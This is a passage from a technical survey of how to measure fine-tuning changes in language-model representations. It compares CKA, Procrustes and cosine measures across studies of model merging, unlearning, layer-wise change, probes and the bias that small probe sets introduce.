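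Xu and colleagues guarded against this by measuring the forget set, the retain set and unrelated text separately. All three showed similar drift when many unlearning requests had heavily damaged the model. That result is weak evidence about milder unlearning, where the change may be confined to the forget set or to certain questions within it, as with the yes-or-no questions above.

The result also depends on which layer is compared. In Yong and colleagues' networks, the first three of four layers had a CKA of about 0.9 with the reference even before unlearning. The methods differed clearly only in the last layer before the output, so an average over all layers would have hidden most of the difference.

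## One model fine-tuned for several languages, compared layer by layer

An engineer who has fine-tuned one model separately for several languages may want a single model that handles them all. Merging combines the checkpoints' weights, for example by averaging them, without further training. Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) tested merging on translation models in *One Model to Translate Them All?* and used CKA to explain why it often failed.

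The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct eight times, once for each direction between English and each of Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, using 5 to 10 million sentence pairs per language. They then merged the checkpoints with four methods and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. For translation into English, the specialised checkpoints averaged 32.6 on their own languages, the best merged model 22.1 and the original model 10.8. For translation out of English, the specialised checkpoints averaged 18.2, the best merged model 3.6 and the original model 2.3, so merging lost almost all of the gain from fine-tuning.

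### Source tokens and target tokens

Each probe text contained an instruction, a source sentence and its translation. The group averaged the hidden states over the source tokens and, separately, over the target tokens, so each sentence pair supplied one source row and one target row. They compared every checkpoint with the original model and with the three other checkpoints trained in the same direction. Up to layer 11, average CKA was at least 0.985 in every comparison. The table gives the values at layer 36, the final layer.

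| Checkpoint | Source, with original | Source, with other checkpoints | Target, with original | Target, with other checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Hindi | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| English to Bengali | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| English to Tamil | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| English to Telugu | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Hindi to English | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Bengali to English | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
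| Tamil to English | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Telugu to English | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The four checkpoints that translate out of English have very similar hidden states on the English sentences but very different ones on the translations. Most of this difference appears in the last layer. One layer earlier, CKA between pairs of them on target tokens was still 0.69 to 0.89.

The high source-token scores at layer 36 have little bearing on translation. In this kind of model, a later token can use an earlier token's state only in the next layer. Layer 36 is the last layer, so the source tokens' states there never affect the translation. This fits the results for translation into English, where the checkpoints disagreed more on source tokens but merged better.

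The low target CKA scores may partly just reflect that the checkpoints had learned to write different languages, because one matrix multiplication turns the last hidden state into scores for the next token. The checkpoints in each comparison seem to have read the same text, so a Telugu checkpoint, for example, would have read Hindi translations. The printed formula could also mean that each checkpoint read its own language, but the averages at layer 34 would then violate the triangle inequality for CKA angles.

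Averaging over tokens also affects the score, because it keeps what the tokens of a sentence have in common and shrinks what is specific to each. Suppose two checkpoints share a sentence-level part with variance 1 and have unrelated token-level parts with variance 9, all spread over the same directions. With one token per sentence, the shared part is a tenth of the variance and CKA is about 0.01. Averaging 30 tokens reduces the token-level variance to 0.3 and raises CKA to about 0.59. CKA between averaged states can therefore be high even when the checkpoints' states for individual tokens differ substantially.

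### Sibling checkpoints

Comparing checkpoints fine-tuned from the same original model shows which changes are common to all of them and which are specific to one. On the English source sentences, the fine-tuned checkpoints had a CKA of about 0.6 with the original but above 0.95 with one another, so training had changed their representations in much the same way.

Direct distances allow a more exact split. Suppose the movement of each sibling consists of a common part and a specific part of equal size in both siblings, with no correlation between any of the parts. Let D₀ be the root-mean-square distance from the original to a sibling, and D₁ the distance between the siblings. Then

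D₀² = common² + specific²
D₁² = 2 × specific²
common² = D₀² − D₁²/2

If the two siblings are each at a distance of 5 from the original and 4 from each other, the common part accounts for 17/25, or 68 per cent, of each sibling's squared movement.

Four of the robot-control models in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* were siblings fine-tuned on different sets of tasks. Their similarity to one another was 0.998 to 0.999 at layer 16 and 0.973 to 0.992 at layer 31. Like the translation checkpoints, they differed mainly near the output, but by far less.

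### The link with failed merging

Gain and colleagues first ruled out the possibility that each language used its own neurons. They recorded how often each feed-forward neuron was active, and the cosine similarity of these rates between siblings was typically above 0.98 in the middle and upper layers. But the main directions of variation on target tokens diverged in the upper layers, consistent with the CKA results. They conclude that merging fails because it averages incompatible representations within the same neurons.

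To test this, they took the best merged model for translation out of English and replaced its last five layers with those of the checkpoint for the target language. Average BLEU rose from 3.6 to 7.2, whereas replacing five random earlier layers raised it only to 4.2. The last layers therefore account for part of the loss in quality, but the modified model still scored far below the specialised checkpoints' 18.2.

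The original model's weakness in these languages also mattered. In a second experiment, with German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian as target languages, the original model averaged 19.4, the best merged model 20.9 and the specialised checkpoints 24.8. If the explanation is right, these checkpoints should have higher target-side CKA, but the paper gives no CKA values for them.

CKA is an incomplete test of whether two checkpoints will merge well, because merging combines weights coordinate by coordinate. If one checkpoint were a copy of the other with every hidden coordinate's sign reversed, CKA would be 1, but the average of their embedding matrices would be zero. Checkpoints fine-tuned from the same model are unlikely to differ in this way, but the cosine similarity between their centred states would reveal it if they did.

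### Comparing distances at different depths

An experimenter can locate a change by plotting a measure against depth. Plain Euclidean distance is hard to interpret in such a plot because the length of the states varies with depth. Every layer adds its output to a running state, and as *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains, the state tends to grow unless the additions point against it. *Peri-LN* (2025) found that the variance of the states can grow exponentially with depth in trained models of the usual design, which normalise each layer's input but not its output.

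The running state also carries early changes forward. Suppose fine-tuning changes only the first layer, so that the two checkpoints' states differ by a vector of length 1, and all later layers add the same outputs in both. The distance is then 1 at every layer, as if the whole network had changed. If the states grow from a length of 10 to 40, the relative distance falls from 0.10 to 0.025. If the difference is also at right angles to the state, the cosine rises from 0.995 to 0.9997. The difference stays the same size while the states grow, so both measures make later layers seem to undo the change.

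If the later layers add outputs that differ between inputs, these make up a growing part of both Gram matrices, so CKA rises towards 1. If the added outputs are the same for every input, centring removes them and CKA does not change.

To find the layer responsible, an experimenter can compare what each layer adds instead of the running state. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measures a layer's contribution within one model as the state after it minus the state before it. For two checkpoints, the change in the contribution of layer ℓ is

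(y_ℓ − y_{ℓ−1}) − (x_ℓ − x_{ℓ−1})

This still includes the layer's response to an altered input. Feeding the first checkpoint's state into both versions of the layer removes that response and leaves only the effect of the layer's own weights.

Cosine has one advantage over relative distance here, because normalisation makes the next block depend far more on a state's direction than on its length, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* points out. But massive activations can make both measures understate a change. They can dominate a state's length while adding little variance between inputs, as *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes. For example, if a state has length 100 but differs from the average state by only 5, a movement of 2 gives a relative distance of 0.02, while dividing by the deviation from the average gives 0.40.

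CKA does not need this correction for length, but equal CKA values at two layers do not necessarily mean equal change. The earlier examples showed that CKA depends on how the variance is distributed over directions, which also varies with depth.

### Where the change usually appears

Most published profiles, like those in the first section, show the largest change near the output. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), CKA between the original and fine-tuned versions of OLMo2-32B stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the end. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) found the lowest CKA at the third-to-last layer. Paraphrasing its 150 prompts or repeating the fine-tuning with other random seeds hardly changed the profile (correlation of 0.99 in both cases). Li and colleagues plotted CKA against relative depth, the layer's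 number divided by the total, to compare models with different numbers of layers.

A model fine-tuned to estimate flood depth from photographs is an exception. *Mechanistic Interpretability-Guided Selective Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Centimeter-Level Flood Depth Estimation* (2026) reports a minimum CKA of 0.395 at layer 17, with values of 0.68 to 0.78 at layers 23 to 38. Dilution by later layers could produce that recovery. (Whether the layers that change most matter most for the output is a separate question.)

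### 240 fine-tuning runs

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) tested the pattern on 15 language models with 110 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Most were transformers, but one was a recurrent network and another a state-space model, both of which process text through a running memory. The training objectives ranged from predicting words to contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent two altered versions of a sentence similarly.

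Billa averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each of 290 probe texts and measured change at seven depths, using both Procrustes distance after centring and scaling, which runs from 0 to √2, and 1 − CKA. He then fitted a straight line to each measure's seven values. Without the control described below, the slope was positive, meaning more change towards the output, in 189 of 190 runs, and the two measures always agreed on its sign.

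The pattern is less regular than that count suggests. Two of the five training conditions favour a positive slope by design, because one freezes the lower half of the layers and the other gives lower layers a smaller learning rate. A positive slope also doesn't mean that the change is largest at the output. When Pythia-160m was trained with a contrastive objective, the Procrustes distance was 0.13 at the first depth, between 0.98 and 1.18 at the next five, and 0.57 at the last. The low first value was enough to make the slope positive.

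How concentrated the change appears also depends on which measure is used. Billa reports that the last layer accounts for 98 to 100 per cent of the total CKA change in GPT-2 and OPT, but about half in Pythia. The table shows the same calculation for his figures from single runs trained to predict words.

| Model | Last layer's share, Procrustes | Last layer's share, squared Procrustes | Last layer's share, 1 − CKA |
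|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 27% | 42% | 44% |
| Pythia-160m | 28% | 48% | 59% |
| OPT-125m | 56% | 87% | 100% |
| GPT-2 medium | 62% | 93% | 99% |

Most of the difference arises because, for small changes, 1 − CKA grows roughly with the square of the distance, which makes the largest change in a profile stand out more. The rest probably comes from directions with very high variance. Just before the last layer, OPT's Procrustes distance was 0.075, while its CKA change rounded to zero.

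The way software records hidden states may add to the jump at the end. Common libraries apply the model's final normalisation to the last layer's states but not to the others. That normalisation can shrink dominant coordinates, so that CKA reflects differences they had masked. The same effect may contribute to the drop between layers 35 and 36 in the translation models.

### Equal weight updates at every layer

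Later layers are closer to the training loss and may receive larger weight updates, which alone could explain the slope. Billa therefore rescaled the updates after every training step so that each layer's weights changed by 0.1 per cent of their size. The table gives the Procrustes slopes for predicting the next word.

| Model | Ordinary updates | Equal updates |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 0.21 | 0.30 |
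| OPT-1.3B | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.17 | 0.27 |

Among the smaller models, the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 cases for BERT, OPT and GPT-2, where each block's feed-forward part takes the result of its attention part as input. It stayed positive in only 2 of 8 cases for Pythia and CodeGen, where both parts take the same state as input. At 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters, the slope was positive in both designs. Unequal updates therefore explain some of the late concentration, but in some models they don't explain all of it.

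The control was meant to produce about as much total change as ordinary training, but in Pythia-160m its seven Procrustes distances added up to five times as much, so the slope may have disappeared partly because the forced updates disrupted the early layers. Even with equal updates, changes can still accumulate as the state passes through the network, so a slope that survives the control doesn't necessarily mean that the later layers learned more.

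### Direct distance and CKA on the same 36 layers

Procrustes distance ignores rotation, as CKA does, so Billa's runs don't compare CKA with a fully direct measure. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-4B on revised cancer guidelines in four question formats. They then compared each version with the original at all 36 layers, using cosine distance, relative Euclidean distance and linear CKA on the last token of 1,992 texts about 16 types of cancer.

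| Question format | Relative distance, all layers | Relative distance, last layer | CKA, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended matching | 0.039 | 0.097 | 0.9943 |
| Fill in the blank | 0.047 | 0.114 | 0.9932 |
| Multiple selection | 0.049 | 0.111 | 0.9914 |
| Short answer | 0.055 | 0.127 | 0.9902 |

Extended matching asks the model to match several related cases to one shared list of answers. It changed the hidden states least on both measures, and the short-answer format changed them most. Relative distance and CKA rank all four formats in the same order when averaged over the layers. At the last layer, relative distance swaps the middle two. The gap between them is small, and the paper doesn't report how much the hidden states vary between repeated runs.

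For every format, the relative distance at the last layer was more than twice the average over all layers. Huang and colleagues measured cosine distance at the last layer for models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Extended matching again produced relatively little movement at every size.

Direct and relational profiles are most likely to agree when, as here, the checkpoints share their coordinates and fine-tuning moves the states only slightly. Both then tend to show stable early layers and the largest change near the output. They differ when a few directions dominate the variance, as in OPT, or when most of the movement is a shift shared by all inputs.

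### CKA between neighbouring layers

CKA can also compare layers within one checkpoint. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this to predict, before any fine-tuning, which layers will matter most during fine-tuning. The researchers averaged each layer's CKA with its neighbours and looked for the layers with the lowest average. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the representations changed most between layers 8 and 14 and little after layer 15, whichever texts they used.

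To find out which layers matter, the researchers fine-tuned each model on several datasets, then put a few neighbouring layers at a time back to their original weights and measured the loss. The layers ranked similarly across datasets, with average rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.87. Which layers matter therefore depends largely on the original model, which makes it possible to predict them before fine-tuning.

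Layers can also be compared directly, because the layers of one transformer add to the same running state and so share coordinates. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's contribution relative to the state dropped sharply near the middle and stayed much smaller in later layers, except for the last few.

Low neighbour CKA does not predict where two checkpoints will differ most. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the layers with low neighbour CKA are in the first half of the network, whereas comparisons between checkpoints usually show the largest change near the end. Both findings can hold because a change made in layer 10 can grow through the later layers.

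## Fine-tuned models with equal CKA and different performance

Two fine-tuned versions of a model can have similar CKA with the original and still perform very differently. In *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, Tonmoy (2026) set out to produce such a pair from E5-base-v2, a model that turns texts into vectors so that a search engine can match queries with passages. Both versions were trained on passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches and answers. The first used contrastive training, as the original E5 had. This moves each query's vector closer to the vector of the passage that answers it and further from those of other passages. The second learned to fill in masked words.

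Tonmoy summarises the two versions as having a CKA of about 0.83 with the original and sharing about 48 per cent of each text's ten nearest neighbours with it. The contrastive version's search quality stayed within the margin of error of the original's. The masked-word version lost 10.2 points on MS MARCO and 12.7 on NFCorpus, a medical collection. (The points measure how high the relevant passages rank among the first ten results, on a scale of 0 to 100.)

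The full results show a looser match than the summary suggests. The last column gives CKA on NFCorpus passages, but the first two columns of scores use MS MARCO texts.

| Change to E5-base-v2 | Neighbours kept | CKA | MS MARCO | NFCorpus | CKA on NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random low-rank change | 0.973 | 1.000 | 0.0 | +3.4 | 1.000 |
| Contrastive, LoRA | 0.597 | 0.884 | −2.1 | −1.4 | 0.908 |
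| Contrastive, all weights | 0.569 | 0.854 | −2.8 | −1.6 | 0.893 |
| Random noise in the weights | 0.570 | 0.880 | −1.3 | −6.6 | 0.864 |
| Masked words, Wikipedia | 0.479 | 0.820 | −9.7 | −11.8 | 0.768 |
| Masked words, MS MARCO | 0.434 | 0.807 | −10.2 | −12.7 | 0.738 |

Several rows are controls. Masked-word training did about as much damage on MS MARCO passages as on Wikipedia, so unfamiliar text did not cause the damage. Contrastive training gave similar results whether it changed all the weights or only a LoRA correction. A random low-rank change of the same size as the contrastive LoRA's barely moved the hidden states, so neither the rank nor the size of the weight change explains how far contrastive training moved them.

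The masked-word models have the lowest CKA and the largest losses, and CKA varied by only 0.002 to 0.003 between training runs. CKA also puts the last five models in almost the right order for both benchmarks. Tonmoy's conclusion that neither CKA nor the neighbour score distinguishes the harmless changes from the harmful ones is therefore too strong. However, CKA does not indicate the size of the loss. Between contrastive training of all the weights and masked-word training on Wikipedia, CKA drops by only 0.034, while the loss on MS MARCO more than triples.

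Contrastive LoRA and random noise have the closest CKA values in the table, 0.884 and 0.880, but the noisy model lost 6.6 points on NFCorpus and the contrastive model lost 1.4. When CKA is measured on NFCorpus passages, the values are 0.908 for contrastive LoRA and 0.864 for random noise, and CKA correctly ranks all five models by their loss on that benchmark. Part of CKA's apparent failure to reflect performance therefore came from measuring CKA on one kind of text and performance on another.

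A second experiment, on BERT, is harder to reconcile with using change as a measure of damage. BERT was originally trained largely to fill in masked words. More of this training, on MS MARCO, left 84 per cent of neighbours in place and raised the NFCorpus score by 1.2 points. Contrastive training left only 32 per cent in place but raised the score by 16.0 points. BERT starts out as a poor search model, with a score of 7.0, so it needed a large change. Similarity to the original cannot distinguish an improvement from a loss, because it does not measure which checkpoint is better.

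Tonmoy attributes both results to how well the new training objective agrees with the original one, but infers the agreement from the type of objective, not from measured gradients. The E5 comparison covers only one model, with three runs per trained condition. The planned comparison at equal neighbour scores failed on BERT because masked-word training moved the model too little.

### A faint direction that the output needs

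One way for performance to collapse at a high CKA follows from the formula. Suppose a layer's centred states vary along two perpendicular directions, with variances of 100 and 10, and further training removes all variation along the second. The squared direct distance is then 10/110, or 9.1 per cent, of the original states' total squared length, which makes the centred relative distance 0.30. But

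CKA = 100² / (100 × √(100² + 10²)) = 0.995

If the first direction encodes the subject of a review and the second its sentiment, losing the second removes all the information a sentiment classifier uses. The second direction can still matter despite its low variance, because the next layer can multiply it by a large weight.

For any set of deleted principal components, with λᵢ the variance along component i,

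CKA = √(Σ kept λᵢ² / Σ all λᵢ²)
Procrustes similarity = √(Σ kept λᵢ / Σ all λᵢ)

In a layer of width 768 whose principal component variances fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, keeping only the first 23 components discards 48 per cent of the variance. CKA between the original and truncated representations is still 0.99, while Procrustes similarity drops to 0.72.

It is unknown whether E5 lost faint directions of this kind. Search quality could also have suffered from a change that CKA doesn't detect when measured on only one kind of text. A search engine compares queries with passages, so if training moves all the queries by one vector and all the passages by another, the matches between them can break even though CKA is 1 within each group. Measuring CKA on a mix of queries and passages would detect this change.

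### Tests of the measures against behaviour

In 2021, *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* ran the deletion experiment on real hidden states. The researchers removed the principal components of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with the smallest. At each stage they trained a linear probe to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They counted a deletion as detected once the measured difference exceeded the difference between two BERT models pre-trained from different random seeds.

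| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe's accuracy started at 80 per cent, and guessing gives 50. CKA therefore detected the deletion only after the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

PWCCA failed the opposite test. It measured a greater distance between layer 7 of one BERT model and layer 7 of another than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same model, so changing the random seed affected the distance more than even a large change in depth. CKA could distinguish layer 7 of the second model from layers 4 and 10 of the first. Two checkpoints of one model are normally much closer than two separately trained models, so a detection threshold based on repeated fine-tuning runs would be lower, and CKA might detect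 the deletion sooner.

The researchers then ranked many models by their distance from the best performer and by their difference in performance from it. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the two rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| What varied | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer, pre-training seed | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components, pre-training seed | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
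| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Both seeds | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The third row is the closest to a comparison of checkpoints. It covers 100 copies of one pre-trained BERT, fine-tuned with different seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their accuracy was similar on ordinary sentence pairs but ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent on pairs where the sentences share words but one does not follow from the other. The hidden states came only from ordinary pairs, so all three measures gave some information about behaviour on inputs outside the probe set. A correlation of about 0.5 is still too weak to predict how any one model will perform. In the last two rows, where the accuracies varied less, the measures were close to useless.

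Procrustes distance did consistently well in these tests, but a larger benchmark gives less support for using it as the default. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 measures on six tests, using 14 architectures for text, images and graphs. Islam and colleagues used this benchmark to test their outlier-resistant measure. No measure ranked first in all three domains. Over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph networks.

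CKA can rank first in language without tracking accuracy. The next table shows results for BERT on sentiment classification. The first two columns give each measure's rank correlation with differences between models that vary only in their random seeds. The last two show how well each measure separates groups of models trained with different proportions of random labels, or with different access to a giveaway clue in the text. A score of 1 in these columns is perfect separation.

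| Measure | Accuracy | Output probabilities | Random labels | Giveaway clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Procrustes, scale removed | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Procrustes, scale kept | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Cosine after a fitted rotation | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

CKA was unrelated to the difference in accuracy but moderately related to the difference in output probabilities. Two models can be equally accurate but make errors on different reviews, so accuracy is a poor standard for judging a similarity measure when the models perform about equally well.

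The two Procrustes rows differ only in whether the researchers first divided each state matrix by its overall size. In the random-labels column, that division lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.49. The size of the states evidently distinguished models that had memorised random labels from models that had learned the task. CKA is invariant to size by construction, so it can't detect this difference. A cosine taken after one fitted rotation separated the two groups almost perfectly.

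Klabunde and colleagues used only the last hidden layer, and their BERT models came from different pre-training runs. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how well plain direct distance would perform on checkpoints that share coordinates.

### What a linear readout can recover

These results might suggest that CKA describes only geometry and has no connection with function. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, showed that it has a precise one. Let z be a list of target values, one for each input, such as 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. A linear readout multiplies the centred states by a vector of weights w to give Xw. Choose the w that maximises

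z'Xw − (b/2)‖w‖²

where b sets a penalty on large weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives w = X'z/b, so the readout is XX'z/b, which is proportional to Kz. The second checkpoint's readout for the same target is proportional to Lz. Their agreement is the dot product z'KLz. Now average over many targets whose values have equal variance and are uncorrelated between inputs, so that E[zz'] is the identity matrix:

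E[z'KLz] = tr(KL) = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ

This is the numerator of CKA, and dividing it by the square root of each checkpoint's average agreement with itself gives CKA. A CKA of 0.995 therefore means that readouts of this kind agree almost completely on average over all these targets.

An average over many tasks can hide a failure on the one that matters. In the layer with variances 100 and 10, the unnormalised agreement is 10,000 for a target along the first direction and 0 for a target along the second, which cannot be read from the altered checkpoint at all. The score hardly changes because the first target had 100 times the weight of the second before the alteration.

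The penalty on large weights also affects how similar the two readouts are. For a target that depends equally on both directions, the original readout uses them in the ratio 100 to 10. It largely ignores the second direction even before the deletion, so the readouts before and after have a cosine of 0.995. Ordinary least squares, the readout that corresponds to CCA, has no such penalty and would use both directions equally, which would lower the cosine to 0.71. A trained output layer may be closer to ordinary least squares than to the penalised readout.

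The targets in the average are also unlike most real tasks, which tend to give similar inputs similar answers. Harvey and colleagues allow for other distributions of targets by placing the matrix E[zz'] between K and L. They also derive the best and worst agreement over all targets of length 1, as the largest and smallest eigenvalues of (KL + LK)/2. The worst case is of little practical use with centred states, because a target with the same value for every input always scores 0. An experimenter who knows which task matters can put its labels in place of z and compute

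z'KLz / (‖Kz‖ ‖Lz‖)

This is the cosine between the two readouts for that task, though it keeps the same bias towards high-variance directions.

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) call two sets of states functionally similar for a task when neither contains information about the answer that the other lacks. The sets are representationally similar when neither contains information about the input that the other lacks. Representational similarity guarantees functional similarity on every task whose answer the input determines. The converse does not hold, because two models can be functionally similar on one task and still discard different details that are irrelevant to it. Representational similarity requires exactly equal information, so a CKA of 0.995 does not provide the guarantee.

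Their practical test is stitching, which feeds one model's states through a fitted map into the other model's upper layers, as Csiszárik and colleagues did with image networks. Almudévar and Ortega show that stitching has to be tested in both directions. In the two-coordinate example, a map from the original states to the altered ones works perfectly because it only has to delete the sentiment coordinate. The reverse map fails because it would have to recreate each review's sentiment from its subject.

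### Sparse-autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders allow a more detailed comparison than one score per layer. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, the autoencoder features diverged far more than the hidden states they came from. The table gives the figures by layer for Gemma 3 1B fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| Layer | Cosine between hidden states | Cosine between features |
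|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

The paper presents the gap as evidence that fine-tuning changed the meaning of states whose direction barely changed. At least two aspects of the method would widen the gap even if the meaning had changed little. The autoencoder subtracts a fixed vector from each state before encoding it, which can work much like centring. The hidden-state cosine includes the average state, which can keep it at 0.96 even when the centred states are unrelated, as in the earlier example. The autoencoder also sets every feature below a threshold to zero, so with a threshold of 1, a feature whose value before this step drops from 1.05 to 0.95 becomes inactive. Measuring the centred cosine and the effect of random movements of the same size would show how much of the gap is left to explain.

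The names of the altered features need similar care. In the same version of the model, another language model used short descriptions to classify the ten features that switched on or off most often at layer 22. It classified four of them (40 per cent) as concerning computer code, although the task involved none.

*Feature Drift*, by Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), reports that autoencoders trained on base models also worked on chat models, as in the earlier transfer tests, but that individual features became active on different inputs. Some features had begun to respond to harmful instructions in the chat models. The paper goes beyond the earlier tests with causal interventions on these features, which confirmed that they mediate refusals. A cosine between features could not have established this link to behaviour. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts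 instead of adding new ones.

### Layers that change and layers that matter

Li and colleagues found that the layers that changed most were often not the ones the task depended on. The parts of the model that mattered for the task were also much more concentrated than the parts that changed. Keeping only the 400 top-ranked connections preserved at least 90 per cent of the original task performance in the settings they checked. Changes in attention, the pattern of which tokens each token draws on, were spread over more layers.

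They also tested whether shared components explain why training on one task harms another. Across 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks, the damage tended to be greater when the important components overlapped more. When they repeated the fine-tuning with the shared components frozen, performance on the second task was 2 to 84 per cent better than after ordinary fine-tuning in all nine combinations they report. They compared this with training all the weights, not with freezing an equal number of other components, so some of the benefit may come from training less of the network.

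They corrupted signals inside the fine-tuned model, so their main result is about what that model uses. A component that is essential in that test may have been just as essential before fine-tuning, in which case it contributed nothing to the improvement. To find which changes produced the new behaviour, an experimenter has to exchange hidden states or weights between the two checkpoints.

### Equal states and unrelated updates

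Even identical hidden states leave open what a model will learn next. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proved this for the output layer, the matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score for each label. For one example with hidden state a, let e be the error, meaning the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. The gradient of the loss with respect to the output matrix is the table of products ea'. The dot product between the gradients of two examples is therefore

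(a₁ · a₂)(e₁ · e₂)

Similarity between hidden states affects only the first factor. Suppose two tasks use the same texts and the same network, but the first chooses between labels 1 and 2 and the second between labels 3 and 4. If the network initially gives each task's two labels equal probability, the errors on one text might be (−0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) for the first task and (0, 0, −0.5, 0.5) for the second. Their dot product is 0, so the two updates are orthogonal even though the hidden states are identical and CKA is 1. Comparing a task with itself also gives a CKA of 1, but its updates align perfectly. CKA alone therefore doesn't determine how well the updates align.

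The proof relies on labels that do not overlap, but Sweeney found a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B with its full vocabulary. The tasks used the same prompts and changed only the word standing for each label, so the hidden states were identical across tasks. Using hidden states to choose the best training data succeeded 20 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, while a score that included the errors succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time. Hidden states alone were competitive with that score across 100 domains with ordinary differences in subject matter.

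This result is about how a model will respond to further training, not how well a finished checkpoint performs. It is relevant to anyone who uses high CKA between tasks to predict that training on one will improve performance on the other.

### Probes, patching and output comparisons

In the example with variances 100 and 10, a sentiment probe would expose the loss immediately, provided that someone thought to test sentiment.

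The probe needs enough data. Tonmoy trained two probes on identical E5 vectors to recognise the intent of banking queries. One used 2,000 examples and a fixed penalty on the weights, and reached 63.5 per cent accuracy. The other used 10,000 examples and a penalty chosen by cross-validation, and reached 92.1 per cent. During contrastive fine-tuning, the weaker probe's accuracy rose to about 78 per cent, while the stronger probe's stayed near 93. A researcher using only the weaker probe would have reported a large improvement in the model, but most of the gain came from the vectors becoming easier for a poorly fitted probe to classify.

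Activation patching can show whether the model uses what a probe finds, which even a good probe cannot do. Lee and colleagues used it on unlearned models. If restoring only the second direction in the altered model brings the sentiment answers back, the loss of that direction caused the failure. As a control, the experimenter can copy an equally large change in a random direction. Patching assumes that the checkpoints share coordinates, so it would fail on the rotated model described earlier unless the experimenter first undid the rotation. A direct measure such as the centred cosine is therefore a useful check before patching.

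Output comparisons measure behaviour directly. They should go input by input, because two classifiers that are each 90 per cent accurate can disagree on as many as 20 per cent of inputs. Comparing output probabilities also detects changes too small to alter an answer. In Shenfeld and colleagues' digit networks, the KL divergence predicted forgetting far better than hidden-state distance did. For a search model such as E5, the equivalent is to compare the ranked passages for each query, since users receive that ranking.

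## How many inputs the comparison needs

CKA depends on the size of the probe set as well as on the two checkpoints. On a small probe set, the standard formula can give a high score to two layers that have nothing in common.

Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023), in *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*, compared pre-trained and fine-tuned versions of BERT, GPT-2 and T5. For each of several language-understanding tasks, they ran 100 sentences through both checkpoints and averaged the 768-coordinate hidden states over the tokens of each sentence. They then computed linear CKA at the embedding layer and the 12 layers above it. CKA mostly fell slowly through the early layers and faster in the later ones, and they concluded that fine-tuning affects the last layers most.

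### The score of two unrelated layers

Suppose that both state matrices held nothing but independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each diagonal entry of a Gram matrix is then a state's squared length, about d. An entry off the diagonal adds up d products of unrelated numbers, so it averages 0 and has a typical size of √d. With n diagonal entries and about n² others,

‖K‖² ≈ nd² + n²d

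and the same holds for L. In the numerator of CKA, the diagonal products add up to about nd². The other products are positive as often as negative and largely cancel. Therefore

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

The score is 0.88 for 100 inputs and 768 coordinates, and 0.98 for 100 inputs and 4,096 coordinates. All of it comes from the diagonal of the kernel matrices, where CKA compares each input with itself.

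Real hidden states vary in fewer effective directions than they have coordinates, so their chance level is lower, though never zero. Replacing d with the participation ratio γ gives an estimate of it. This ratio is the effective number of directions, introduced earlier with the altered classifiers, and here it takes the value it would have over a very large set of inputs. The table gives γ/(n + γ) for two layers with the same γ.

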